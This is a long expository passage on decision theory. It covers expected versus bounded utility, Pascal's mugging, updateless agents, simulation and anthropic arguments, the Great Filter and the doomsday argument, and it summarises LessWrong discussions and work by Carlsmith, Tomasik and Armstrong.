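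A self-interested person can pool risks over time. Someone might face the same gamble 10,000 times, with a fresh 100 units at stake each time, and care about the square root of the lifetime total. This person gets the same figures as the impartial agent and should accept. Pooling doesn't work if each gamble puts everything at risk. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* describes a bettor who repeatedly bets everything on a coin flip that triples the money on heads and loses it all on tails. If utility is linear in money, each bet has a positive expected value, yet the bettor is practically certain to end up with nothing. Starting with £1, ten rounds give a 1 in 1,024 chance of £59,049.

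If 10,000 instances each play those ten rounds with independent coins, about ten of them win, the rest lose everything, and the total rises from £10,000 to around £577,000. An impartial agent that takes the square root of the total values playing at about 750, compared with 100 for not playing, so it prefers to play. A self-interested agent that takes the square root of its own money values playing at about 0.24, compared with 1 for not playing.

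### The dispute over linear utility

*Unbounded linear utility functions?* complained that LessWrong treats linear utility as the default, so that if one swan is worth 1.5, ten swans are worth 15. The post argued that this leads to conclusions few people would accept, such as spending all our resources to prevent a 0.001% chance that someone creates 10^100 people and tortures them. A commenter replied that such a chance would be terrifying.

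The same commenter defended a more limited kind of linearity. Suppose there are 100 billion birds and 10 million of them drown every year. Saving 200,000 birds should be worth about a hundred times as much as saving 2,000, because both numbers are tiny compared with the total, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. Even if you cared only about keeping deaths below some threshold, you wouldn't know how close this year's number was to it, so saving more birds would improve your chance of staying below it.

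This is a good reason not to pay the same amount for both rescues, but it doesn't show that utility is linear over the whole range. A critic of linear utility offered a choice between a civilisation of 10^100 happy people and a gamble with a 10% chance of 10^102 happy people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. If utility is linear, the gamble is ten times as good as the safe option, but the critic thought almost everyone would call it reckless. One commenter suspected that people compare the exponents, 100 and 102, and overlook the difference in population, and would tentatively have taken the gamble. Another thought extinction was worse than a score of zero. A penalty of more than 10^101 for extinction would make the safe option better, but if the penalty is fixed, a large enough population in the gamble would outweigh it.

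Linear utility also has trouble with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands $5 and threatens to use magic powers against *N* people if you refuse. However unlikely the story is, some *N* seems large enough to make paying worthwhile. One proposed solution is a "leverage penalty". If only one of *N* people has power over all the others, your chance of being that person is 1/*N*, which cancels the factor of *N* in the stakes.

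The critic answered that an updateless agent can't rely on this. Suppose there are *N* copies of the agent, and a stranger who really has such powers approaches one of them and will kill the rest if that copy refuses to pay. How unlikely any particular copy is to be approached doesn't matter when the agent chooses its policy. A policy of paying saves all the others, so even an agent that cares only about its copies has a reason to pay.

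A commenter pointed out that the copies would also meet ordinary liars. Suppose the stranger's story has a probability of 10^−20, a life is worth $10 million, and one copy in a million meets a liar. Paying saves an expected 10^−13 × *N* dollars' worth of life but costs 5 × 10^−6 × *N* dollars. Both amounts are proportional to *N*, so the agent should refuse however large *N* is. The critic conceded that this seemed right. An updateless agent with linear utility can therefore reject this mugging, although it still has to accept other gambles with a tiny chance of a big enough prize.

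Bounded utility rules out such gambles but has other problems. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas distinguish reckless views from timid ones. On a reckless view, it is worth giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something good enough. On a timid view, it can be right to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. They argue that timid views tend to require implausibly extreme risk aversion and can make events in remote parts of the universe relevant to our choices, even if we can't affect them.

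A utility function equal to the square root of everyone's total units illustrates the second problem. An impartial agent with this function who holds 100 units in an otherwise empty world should refuse to trade them for an even chance of 250 or nothing. If strangers in a distant galaxy hold a million units, the same agent should accept, because √1,000,100 is about 1,000.050 and the gamble's expected utility is about 1,000.062. A self-interested agent can ignore the galaxy because it counts only its own units.

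### Carlsmith's argument for predictable losses

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On expected utility, part 2*, asks why anyone should give up the certainty of saving one life for a 1% chance of saving a thousand, when they will almost certainly save nobody. His first answer breaks the gamble into a series of coin tosses. Suppose you are always indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and tossing a coin to save twice as many. After seven such steps, you are indifferent between saving one person for certain and a roughly 0.8% chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving a thousand offers a higher probability of saving more people, so you should prefer it to saving one person for certain.

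This argument is weaker when the stake is your own life. If you have 40 years left and value years by their square root, each toss must offer you four times as many years to be worth taking, so you would need 655,360 years after seven tosses. With the bounded function *x*/(*x* + 40), even an endless life would only just compensate you for the first toss.

Carlsmith's second argument uses an urn with a hundred numbered balls, where drawing ball 1 saves a thousand people. If Bob is one of them, saving him on ball 2 instead is no better or worse, since both balls are equally likely. By moving people one at a time, you can save ten people whichever ball comes up, which is clearly better than saving one.

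The same reasoning fails for years of your own life unless each year has the same value. Suppose drawing ball 1 gives you a thousand years and drawing any other ball gives you none. If your utility is concave, you would prefer to move a year from ball 1 to ball 2, where it would be your first year instead of your thousandth. The gamble is then worse than ten certain years, so the fact that ten years are better than one doesn't show that the gamble is better than one certain year.

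His third argument is based on what the people in danger would want. If a thousand people are drowning, saving one of them at random gives each a 0.1% chance of living, while the gamble gives each a 1% chance. Each person faces the same two outcomes either way, so everyone should prefer the gamble, however sharply they think the value of extra years declines. An impartial agent that takes the square root of the number of lives saved would still choose to save one person, because 0.01 × √1,000 is about 0.32, which is less than 1. This caution comes from how the agent adds up other people's interests, and it leads to a choice that all of those people would object to.

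Carlsmith acknowledges that his step-by-step argument leads to fanaticism if utility is unbounded, because some prize is then good enough to justify giving up anything for an arbitrarily small chance of it. This is one reason he is interested in bounded utility functions.

A commenter under *On expected utility, part 1* observed that arguments about repeated decisions and arguments about single ones support different conclusions. This matters for UDT because the agent chooses its policy only once, so it can't appeal to a long run of policy choices. A single policy may still cover many independent gambles, as it does for the 10,000 instances.

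### Whether a policy must maximise expected utility

All the agents so far have maximised expected utility, though with different utility functions. *Against Expected Utility* argues that this decision procedure is what goes wrong in Pascal's mugging. According to the post, accepting such bets doesn't solve the problem, because there is always a less probable story with an even larger promised payoff, and the expected utility doesn't converge.

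Some defenders of updatelessness doubt the procedure for a different reason. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, you can take either $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million. If it lands tails, you get nothing. Before the toss, you might prefer the plan of taking the gamble, which gives you a 45% chance of $5 million, to the plan of taking the certain million, which gives you a 50% chance of $1 million. After seeing heads, you might prefer the certain million. Someone with both preferences could pay before the toss to choose the gamble, then pay again after seeing heads to switch to the certain million.

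The usual conclusion is that such preferences are irrational, and that rational preferences satisfy an axiom called independence. It requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a gamble on A to the same gamble with B in its place. Together with some less controversial axioms, independence implies that you choose as if maximising expected utility.

A LessWrong commenter objected that this argument assumes you disregard the tails world once you have seen heads. An updateless agent doesn't, so it keeps to the plan it chose before the toss and never pays to switch. It may therefore violate independence without losing money. The commenter suggested that UDT could start from any consistent ranking of lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Each policy produces one lottery, and the agent picks the policy whose lottery it ranks highest. Another commenter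 went further and argued that if an agent makes only one decision, there are no other decisions for that one to be consistent with.

One reply was that UDT is normally defined in terms of expected utility. The opponent agreed, but thought UDT's developers had kept the formula without asking whether it was still justified. Someone else suggested that paying in the counterfactual mugging violates independence, because losing $50 is worse than losing nothing but becomes better when combined with a chance of $1 million. It doesn't, because the $1 million is available only to those who pay, and an agent that maximises expected dollars over whole policies pays without breaking the axiom.

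A more serious objection is that keeping to the plan may require you to act against what you prefer at the time. After seeing heads, you want the certain million, but the plan requires you to take the gamble. Defenders of UDT already accept something like this when they pay Omega, so they can hardly treat the objection as decisive. The commenter who said that a single decision has nothing to be consistent with still thought that an agent's actions should fit together in some way, and regarded both updatelessness and expected utility as incomplete.

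Even if the opponent is right, only part of the case for expected utility depends on updating. Carlsmith's step-by-step argument does, because it relies on what you would choose after the first coin lands heads. His urn argument, in which nobody learns anything while you move Bob from one ball to another, doesn't depend on updating, and neither does his appeal to what the drowning people would want.

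An agent that doesn't maximize expected utility could be cautious without having concave utility. For example, it might value a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent tries. An even chance of 250 units or nothing is then worth 62.5, because both tries succeed only a quarter of the time. A self-interested agent with 100 units would therefore refuse, even though it values every unit equally. An impartial agent that judges the 10,000 independent gambles by their total would still accept, because the worse of two totals averages about 1,243,000, more than the 1,000,000 units staked.

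This rule doesn't necessarily make an impartial agent refuse a large risk either. In the earlier single-instance gamble, the agent gave up one unit for a 1% chance of 10^10 units for everyone. Both tries succeed with a probability of 0.0001, so the impartial agent values the gamble at a million units and accepts. A self-interested agent that would receive 10,000 of those units only breaks even. An agent that ranked policies by their median outcome would refuse in both cases, because the gamble fails 99 times out of 100.

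## How much risk to take when the number of copies is unknown

The 10,000 instances that pooled their gambles knew their number, but someone deciding whether to take a large risk may not know how many others are making the same choice. If later civilisations simulate their own past in detail, thousands of instances could be living in simulations that will soon end. If other planets have produced civilisations like ours, people there may face the same dangers and reason in the same way. Even an agent that cares only about itself then has to consider whether the other instances share the downsides of a gamble, the benefits, or both.

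### Living for today

Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, considered what people with ordinary preferences should do if they might be living in a simulation. Such people want influence, a good reputation, and a long life without much pain for themselves and others. Hanson weighted the consequences of an action in each kind of world they might be in by the probability of being in that world.

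Hanson gave the example of someone in the future who orders a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium so that they can attend. The simulation might run for a single night and contain only the people in the building and a few others nearby. A simulated guest who knew this would have little reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation would end before they retired and would not include Ethiopia. Nobody could know anything so specific, but Hanson argued that if few simulations last through all of human history, any chance of being in one is a reason to care less about the future and live more for today. He also advised keeping the famous people around you interested, since one of them may be a visitor who will end the simulation when they get bored.

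Suppose you can give up 1 unit of welfare now to get 3 units in thirty years, and *q* is the probability that you are in a simulation that will end before then. Saving has an expected net value of 3 × (1 − *q*) − 1, so it is worthwhile only if *q* is below 2/3.

An updateless agent can reach the same answer without asking whether it is simulated. A 2015 addition to *Anthropics without Reference Classes* recommends thinking of yourself as all your copies at once. Suppose one instance is outside any simulation and *n* others are in simulations that will end early. If they all save, they give up *n* + 1 units in total, and the unsimulated instance later receives 3. An agent that adds up their welfare therefore saves only if *n* is below 2. When *n* is 2, two thirds of the instances are simulated, which is the threshold from Hanson's method. An agent that cares only about its unsimulated self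 saves regardless of how many copies there are.

A LessWrong commenter thought that "you are all your copies" was a correct but incomplete answer. They imagined a device that tells you at midnight whether you are in a simulation, and a second device that then gives you pleasure if you are and pain if you aren't, or the reverse. Nothing you do before midnight has lasting consequences, so the importance of the unsimulated instance can't settle the question. Suppose the second device gives each simulated user 1 unit of pleasure and the unsimulated user 100 units of pain. An agent that adds up its copies should switch it on if there are 999 simulated copies, for a net gain of 899 units, but not if there are ten. To decide for all its copies, the agent still needs a prior over how many there are and a utility function that sets how much each one counts.

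### A gamble that only one instance can win

In the earlier single-instance gamble, a self-interested agent gave up 1 unit for a 1% chance of 10,000, because the expected gain of 100 units was greater than the loss. This case adds 999 simulated copies that face what looks like the same choice. Each copy also gives up 1 unit if the agent accepts, but only the unsimulated instance can win anything, because the simulations end before the prize arrives.

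If the agent cares about all its instances equally, it now compares an expected benefit of 100 units with a total cost of 1,000, and refuses. It would accept only if the prize were more than 100,000 units. An impartial agent whose prize is 10^10 units for everyone together has an expected benefit of 10^8 units, so it still accepts. It would keep accepting as long as there were fewer than a hundred million instances.

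An agent that cares only about its unsimulated body also accepts, since that body's expected gain is still 99 units. Its simulated copies follow the same policy, and each loses a unit for someone else's benefit. An agent that uses "me" to mean whoever is deciding has a 999 in 1,000 chance of being one of those copies, so it has a selfish reason to refuse.

Adding and averaging over the instances give the same answer if there are certainly 1,000 of them. They can disagree if the number is unknown. Suppose there is an even chance that the 999 copies exist and an even chance that the agent has no copies at all. An agent that adds up its instances values the gamble at

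1/2 × (100 − 1,000) + 1/2 × (100 − 1) = −400.5,

and refuses. An agent that averages over the instances in each world values it at

1/2 × (0.1 − 1) + 1/2 × (100 − 1) = 49.05,

and accepts. The first agent accepts only if the copies have less than about a 9.9% chance of existing, while the second accepts unless that chance is above about 99.1%.

Adding corresponds to SIA-like odds, which earlier led a self-interested agent to back a project with a one-in-a-million chance of helping anyone. Here the same odds make the agent more cautious, because most instances lose in the world with more copies. SIA-like odds can therefore make a gamble more or less attractive, depending on whether the copies in the more crowded world win or lose.

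A defender of UDT on LessWrong argued that the agent should decide for all its simulated copies, but that its utility function can give less weight to later events. Copies simulated by a civilisation in the far future may then count for very little. Suppose the weight of an outcome halves every century and the simulations run 1,000 years from now. Each unit that a simulated copy loses then counts for 1/1,024 as much as a unit lost today, and all 999 copies together lose slightly less than one weighted unit. The total weighted loss is about 2 units, so the prize of 10,000 is large enough again.

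But this assumes the agent gets the prize soon. If the prize also takes 1,000 years to arrive, its expected value falls from 100 units to about 0.1, and the agent refuses. A discount steep enough to make the simulations negligible will often do the same to the long-run benefit, since the civilisation that runs them may be part of that benefit. The impartial agent can accept more risk, because even after the discount its prize has an expected value of almost 98,000 units.

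The same commenter pointed out that an updateless agent can never treat all its instances as simulated, because its prior always includes some universe where one is unsimulated. The prize therefore stays in the sum, with a weight that depends on how simple that universe is, but so do the losses to everyone else.

### Good deeds repeated in every simulation

So far we have considered only what the simulated copies could lose. An altruist's copies may also be able to do some good. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, used this possibility to challenge the view that helping people and animals alive today is negligible compared with influencing the next few billion years.

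One defence of that view is that you should act as if you were outside a simulation, because your actions matter far more if you are. Tomasik quotes Michael Vassar as saying that if you think you are Napoleon, and everyone who thinks so is in a mental institution, you should still act like Napoleon. This is good advice if the patients could do nothing more useful. But if each could help a neighbour instead, and there are enough patients, the help they fail to give could outweigh what the real Napoleon achieves.

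Tomasik's calculation compares an action aimed at the far future with one aimed at the present. He measures conscious life in years of typical human experience. *E* is the amount of conscious life on Earth over the next century or two, and *N* is the average amount that a civilisation at our stage will go on to create. *T* is how much more it matters to influence a year of future experience than a year of present experience, perhaps because future experiences are more intense. *D* is a discount for the difficulty of reliably affecting the far future. *F* is the fraction of future life that consists of detailed simulations of planets at about our stage.

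For each real Earth, the long-term action is worth *N* × *T* × *D*, because it works only outside the simulations. The short-term action is worth *E* on the real Earth and another *F* × *N* on the simulated ones, where the agent's copies do the same thing. Dividing the first value by the second gives

L/S = *T* × *D* / (*E*/*N* + *F*).

If nobody runs such simulations, *F* is 0, and the value of the long-term action grows without limit as the future gets larger. If *F* is above 0, the ratio cannot exceed *T* × *D*/*F*, because a larger civilisation also runs more simulations. This bound resembles the leverage penalty some people use against Pascal's mugging, but it comes from counting copies and doesn't require adjusting the prior.

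Tomasik's rough estimates are 10^4 for *T*, 10^−3 for *D* and 10^−6 for *F*, which make the long-term action about ten million times as valuable. Without simulations, and with *E*/*N* at 10^−30, the same estimates would make it 10^31 times as valuable. Simulations therefore remove 24 of the 31 orders of magnitude. The long-term action keeps an advantage of seven orders of magnitude, but this depends on guesses. If future experiences were no more intense or controllable than ours, and a thousandth of them took place in simulations of our period, the two actions would be equally valuable.

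This ratio is the same whether the altruist thinks in terms of probabilities or copies. If there are three simulated Earths for every real one, an altruist who uses SSA has a 1/4 chance of being able to affect the far future. An altruist who identifies with all four copies expects one of them to affect it, while all four can help in the short term. Either way, the simulations reduce the relative value of the long-term action by a factor of four.

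The argument also doesn't require much confidence that the simulations exist. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that *F* is 10^−6, and otherwise it is 0. The 99% chance of no simulations doesn't restore the original ratio, because the short-term action is so much more valuable when there are simulations. Its expected value falls only to about a hundredth of what it was, and the ratio rises from 10^7 to 10^9.

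Some simulations might be long enough to have far futures of their own. If two simulations each ran for a fifth as long as the real future, an agent could influence the equivalent of 1.4 real futures. Tomasik replied that he expected most simulations to be short, because most things with varying lifespans, such as companies and computer processes, include many short-lived examples and a few long-lived ones. Long simulations might also contain simulations of their own, which would have to be smaller.

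Another objection is that duplicates don't matter much. If a thousand people in identical states feel the same relief, perhaps that is hardly better than one person feeling it, and repeating a good deed in every simulation adds little. Tomasik thought this view was wrong. He cited Bostrom's point that if duplicates didn't count, we could never cause any additional pain in an infinite universe, because it would already contain every possible experience. He also thought most simulations would differ slightly from one another. His reply is reasonable for an impartial agent, but a self-interested agent can still average over its copies, as Armstrong's case of the digital person with a chocolate bar suggested.

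Simulations should affect a self-interested agent more than they affect Tomasik's altruist, because the altruist's far future contains an astronomical number of lives and the egoist's contains only its own. Suppose an unsimulated egoist could give up one good year now for a 1 in 1,000 chance of an extra million years. That chance is worth 1,000 years if each year counts equally, so an egoist who adds up the years lost by all its copies will refuse if 1,000 of them are simulated. Tomasik also leaves out simulations like Hanson's party, because an altruist can help hardly anyone there. An egoist has to count them because its own enjoyment is just as real in them.

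Armstrong drew a similar contrast in the comments under *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, his 2017 post. A commenter asked about Boltzmann brains, brains that form by chance from randomly moving particles and could briefly have all your memories. Armstrong answered that you are both the brain and the person on Earth, and control what both of them do. An unselfish agent can usually ignore the brain, because nothing the brain does has consequences. He called selfish preferences "more tricky". If a brain that lasts for one second counts as you, a selfish agent has to count its pleasure during that second.

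### When the choice creates the copies

In all these cases, the simulations exist whatever the agent does. In *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a LessWrong post by pallas, the agent's choice determines whether they exist. You sit at a computer and press "sim" or "not sim". Pressing "sim" creates a thousand simulated copies of you, each of which faces what seems to be the same choice. The original gets $10 for pressing "sim" and $9 for pressing "not sim". A simulated copy gets $2 for "sim" and $1 for "not sim", and its choice creates no further copies. Everyone cares only about the money they will personally get, and since they are identical, they all press the same button.

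Several commenters thought the answer was obvious, because "sim" pays a dollar more whether you are the original or a copy. Others noticed that if you press "not sim", you must be the original and will get $9. If you press "sim", you are one of 1,001 people and almost certainly a copy, so you can expect only

(1 × $10 + 1,000 × $2)/1,001 ≈ $2.01.

pallas compared the game to Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind an open box containing $1,000. Taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than taking the closed one, yet people who take only the closed box end up much richer.

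One commenter thought that anyone who identifies with a single physical body should still press "sim". Pressing it lowers your expected winnings only because it makes you unsure who you are, and the person who was already there ends up no poorer. The commenter compared this to erasing the evidence for global warming, which would make everyone expect fewer disasters without preventing any. But the commenter thought that someone who cares about psychological continuity should avoid pressing "sim", because the copies are continuations of that person as much as the original is.

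Commenters also disagreed about whether such preferences make sense. One argued that a utility function should depend only on the world and that identical agents can't have different ones. Another thought that comparing the original's payoff with a copy's was like comparing ten paperclips with two million lives. Using money gives the payoffs a common scale, but the agent still has to decide whose money counts. A third replied that you can work out your probability of being each person for each button and then calculate an expected payoff, but acknowledged that being able to do this doesn't show that the result means anything.

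An updateless agent can avoid the dispute by specifying a score for each world, but different selfish scores favour different buttons.

| Whose money counts | "Sim" | "Not sim" |
|---|---|---|
| The original's | $10 | $9 |
| Everyone's, added up | $2,010 | $9 |
| Everyone's, averaged | $2.01 | $9 |
| One of 1,001 possible people, with $0 if never created | $2.01 | $0.01 |

Only the agent that averages presses "not sim". The agent in the last row has one chance in 1,001 of being the original, and if it isn't the original, pressing "not sim" means it never exists. It presses "sim" because it values never existing the same as getting nothing. If it valued never existing at more than about $2, it would press "not sim" too.

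A commenter suggested a useful test of the view that "sim" is obviously right, which is to give the simulated copies a horrible punishment instead of a small reward. If each copy loses $100 for pressing "sim" and $101 for pressing "not sim", "sim" is still a dollar better for everyone who might be choosing. But pressing "sim" also creates a thousand people who lose $100 each. In this version, the agents in the last three rows of the table press "not sim", and only an agent that counts nobody but the original presses "sim".

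Another commenter suggested a practical use for this reasoning. If we commit to simulating our ancestors and giving them a pleasant afterlife when they appear to die, we may make our own afterlife more likely. An egoist who believed this might take greater risks with its life. The main objection in the thread was that recreating a world with so much suffering would be cruel. The commenter accepted this as by far the strongest argument against the plan, but considered it a moral objection. An egoist that adds up its copies has a selfish version of the same worry, because each copy must live through its original life before reaching the afterlife.

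### When other civilisations face the same danger

Extra copies can also be the ones who benefit. The Great Filter is whatever stops the universe from filling with life. It may lie behind us, if intelligent life hardly ever evolves, or ahead of us, if most civilisations at our stage die out. Katja Grace argued that SIA makes a late filter more likely, and our survival less likely, because a universe with a late filter contains many more civilisations that reach our stage.

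In 2015 Armstrong turned her argument into a decision problem. Suppose the filter is equally likely to be early or late. If it is late, your civilisation will fail to get through it with probability *p*. (Armstrong's text describes *p* as the chance of getting through, but his formulas use it as the chance of failing.) You can pay a cost *C* to guarantee your civilisation's survival, which is worth *B* to you. You have to decide whether to pay before you know where the filter is, and if it is early, any money you paid is wasted.

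If you consider only your own civilisation, the expected benefit of paying is *Bp*/2, so you should pay if *C* is less than that. Now suppose that an early filter leaves only your civilisation at this stage, while a late one leaves Ω civilisations, all of which make the same decision as you. A total utilitarian values the policy of paying at

1/2 × (−*C*) + 1/2 × Ω(*Bp* − *C*),

which is positive if *C* is less than *Bp*Ω/(Ω + 1). With a benefit of 100, a failure probability of 0.5 and 1,000 civilisations, you should pay up to 25 if you consider only your own and up to about 49.95 if you consider all of them.

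As with the Incubator's tickets, the total utilitarian still gives each possibility a probability of one half. It pays more only because a thousand civilisations benefit if the filter is late, while just one civilisation wastes its money if the filter is early.

A self-interested agent can behave in either way. Suppose each civilisation at this stage has one person who makes the decision, and that *B* and *C* are that person's own benefit and cost. Lower the prior probability of a late filter to 1%. With SSA-like odds, the agent values paying at 0.01 × (50 − *C*) − 0.99 × *C*, so it pays up to 0.5. With SIA-like odds, it multiplies the value of the late-filter world by 1,000:

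0.01 × 1,000 × (50 − *C*) − 0.99 × *C* = 500 − 10.99 × *C*.

The agent will therefore give up at most about 45.5 units. For example, it will give up 40 units for a benefit of 100 that, by the prior, it has only a 0.5% chance of needing. It is completely selfish, but another selfish agent would refuse to give up even 0.8 units for the same chance.

With SIA-like odds, the value of paying rises in proportion to Ω, so the agent only needs to know the average number of civilisations. If a late filter has a 10% chance of leaving 10,000 civilisations and a 90% chance of leaving one, the average is about 1,000 and the agent again pays about 45.5. A small chance of an enormous number of civilisations can therefore determine the decision. With SSA-like odds, the agent pays 0.5 however many civilisations there might be.

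Like the physically selfish philosopher, someone who cares only about Anna can arrive at the higher price without counting anyone else. Suppose Anna's planet is one of 1,000, and that all of them produce civilisations if the filter is late but only one does if it is early. If the filter is early, she has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing and losing her money. This reasoning works even if the decisions on other planets aren't linked with hers.

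A commenter under *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* described a case where the number of civilisations is known to be a thousand. Of these, 999 will die out whatever they do, and one can survive if it spends enormous sums on prevention, but nobody knows which one. The commenter thought that people who care only about their own civilisation should give up and enjoy themselves, and that those who also care about the others should spend the money.

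Whether a civilisation should pay for prevention depends on how much survival is worth. If 1,000 civilisations each pay 1 unit and only one of them benefits, someone who cares only about their own civilisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of benefiting, and should pay if its survival is worth more than 1,000 units. An impartial agent has the same threshold, because it counts a thousand costs and one benefit. The impartial agent is more likely to pay only because it may value a civilisation's survival more, for example by counting all its future inhabitants. The number of civilisations affects the two agents differently only if it varies between possible worlds.

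In an earlier model of Armstrong's, selfish agents would pay more than unselfish ones to enlarge a population. Two people exist, and someone asks a randomly chosen one of them to pay $*Y* to create a third. If the third person exists, each of the three gets a benefit worth $1. Armstrong reasoned that a selfish person has a one-in-three chance of being the one who pays, so they value the policy of paying at 1 − *Y*/3 and would pay up to $3. People who care about each other's money count the whole loss, so they value the policy at 1 − *Y* and would pay no more than $1.

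The size of this difference depends on some questionable choices in the model. The third person can't pay for their own creation. Someone certain to be one of the first two has a one-in-two chance of paying, which lowers the selfish price to $2. The unselfish people add up everyone's losses but count the benefit only once. If they added up all three benefits, they too would pay up to $3. Even so, the model illustrates how an updateless egoist may support an expensive project because somebody else will probably pay for it.

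### Doomsday and the value of later generations

People who use SSA face a more familiar argument for expecting an early end, the doomsday argument. Suppose you are roughly the 100 billionth human, and the total will be 200 billion if we die out soon or 200 trillion if we don't. If you were picked at random from all the humans who will ever live, you would be a thousand times as likely to have that position in the shorter history. The argument's conclusion is that you should multiply your odds of early extinction by a thousand.

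Anthropic decision theory doesn't assign a probability to having a particular position, so Armstrong looked for a decision in which agents would behave as if they accepted this conclusion. In his 2015 model, each generation survives to produce the next with probability *p*, and the number of people who have ever lived grows by a factor of *q* with each generation. (Armstrong calls *p* the probability of extinction, but in his formulas it is the probability of survival.) The present generation can consume a resource worth *X* or leave it to the next generation, which will get *rX* from it.

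A total utilitarian values waiting at *prX*, so it waits if *pr* is greater than 1. An agent that cares about average welfare divides every benefit by the number of people who will ever live. Let *A* be the expected value of one divided by that number, so that consuming now is worth *XA*. If humanity reaches the next generation, its future looks the same except that all population figures are *q* times as large. A unit of welfare then raises the average by only *A*/*q*. Waiting is worth *prXA*/*q*, so the agent waits only if *pr*/*q* is greater than 1.

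With a 60% chance of survival and population growth of 50% per generation, the total utilitarian waits if the resource will grow by a factor of more than about 1.67. The agent that cares about the average waits only if the factor is more than 2.5, as if it thought humanity had only a 40% chance of surviving, although it agrees that the chance is 60%. It is less patient because a benefit of fixed size raises the average less when there are more people.

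So far, the agent has considered a single generation. An updateless agent chooses one policy for all the generations it might be in, which can make it either more or less patient. Suppose a distant generation expects the total number of people to grow tenfold instead of by half. If its members chose a policy for their generation alone, they would use a discount factor of 0.6/10 = 0.06. But that generation is unlikely to exist, and its welfare would have little effect on the average, so a single policy for all generations would use a factor close to 0.4.

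Armstrong's 2017 post describes the same behaviour using bets. Suppose humanity survives with probability *p*, and that *m* people will ever live if it dies out early and *M* if it survives. You can buy a ticket that pays $1 if humanity survives. If you care about the average, you will pay at most

*p*′ = (*p*/*M*) / [(1 − *p*)/*m* + *p*/*M*].

With an even chance of survival and a hundred times as many people in the longer history, that is about 1 cent, whereas a total utilitarian would pay 50 cents. Someone who assumed you were a total utilitarian would conclude that you thought humanity was almost certainly doomed. This only affects bets on survival, because the population figures cancel out in a bet on an unrelated coin toss.

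Armstrong had said in an earlier discussion, with some oversimplification, that selfish people may have a doomsday problem but wouldn't care about it, while selfless people would care but don't have one. A commenter under the 2017 post gave a reason for selfish people to care. Suppose you count yourself only among people who know about the doomsday argument. The commenter believed such people first appeared in 1983, in which case the argument implies that the group will disappear within decades, possibly because everyone dies. Another commenter had thought of the argument independently and was sure that many others had too over the centuries. Armstrong disagreed that there is a natural group to count yourself among. In his view, our risk of dying is whatever the ordinary evidence indicates.

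Whether a selfish person bets like a doomsayer depends on how her utility function accounts for her place in history. If she cares about Anna, who is alive today whether or not humanity survives, she pays up to 50 cents for the ticket. If she starts by giving herself an equal chance of being anyone who ever lives, as Harsanyi's chooser does, she is a hundred times less likely to be a ticket-holder in the longer history, so she pays 1 cent. If she starts from a fixed list of possible people, some of whom never exist in the shorter history, she is equally likely to be a ticket-holder in both histories, so she pays 50 cents.

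These differences also affect how much she would sacrifice for later generations. Suppose everyone in the early population gives up 1 unit, and each later person gains *b* units if humanity survives. With the same figures as before, Harsanyi's chooser approves of the policy if *b* exceeds about 1.02, while the chooser with a fixed list approves if it exceeds about 0.02. Both are self-interested, and both may later find that they are among those who must give up the unit. An agent that has always cared only about Anna rejects the policy however large *b* is.
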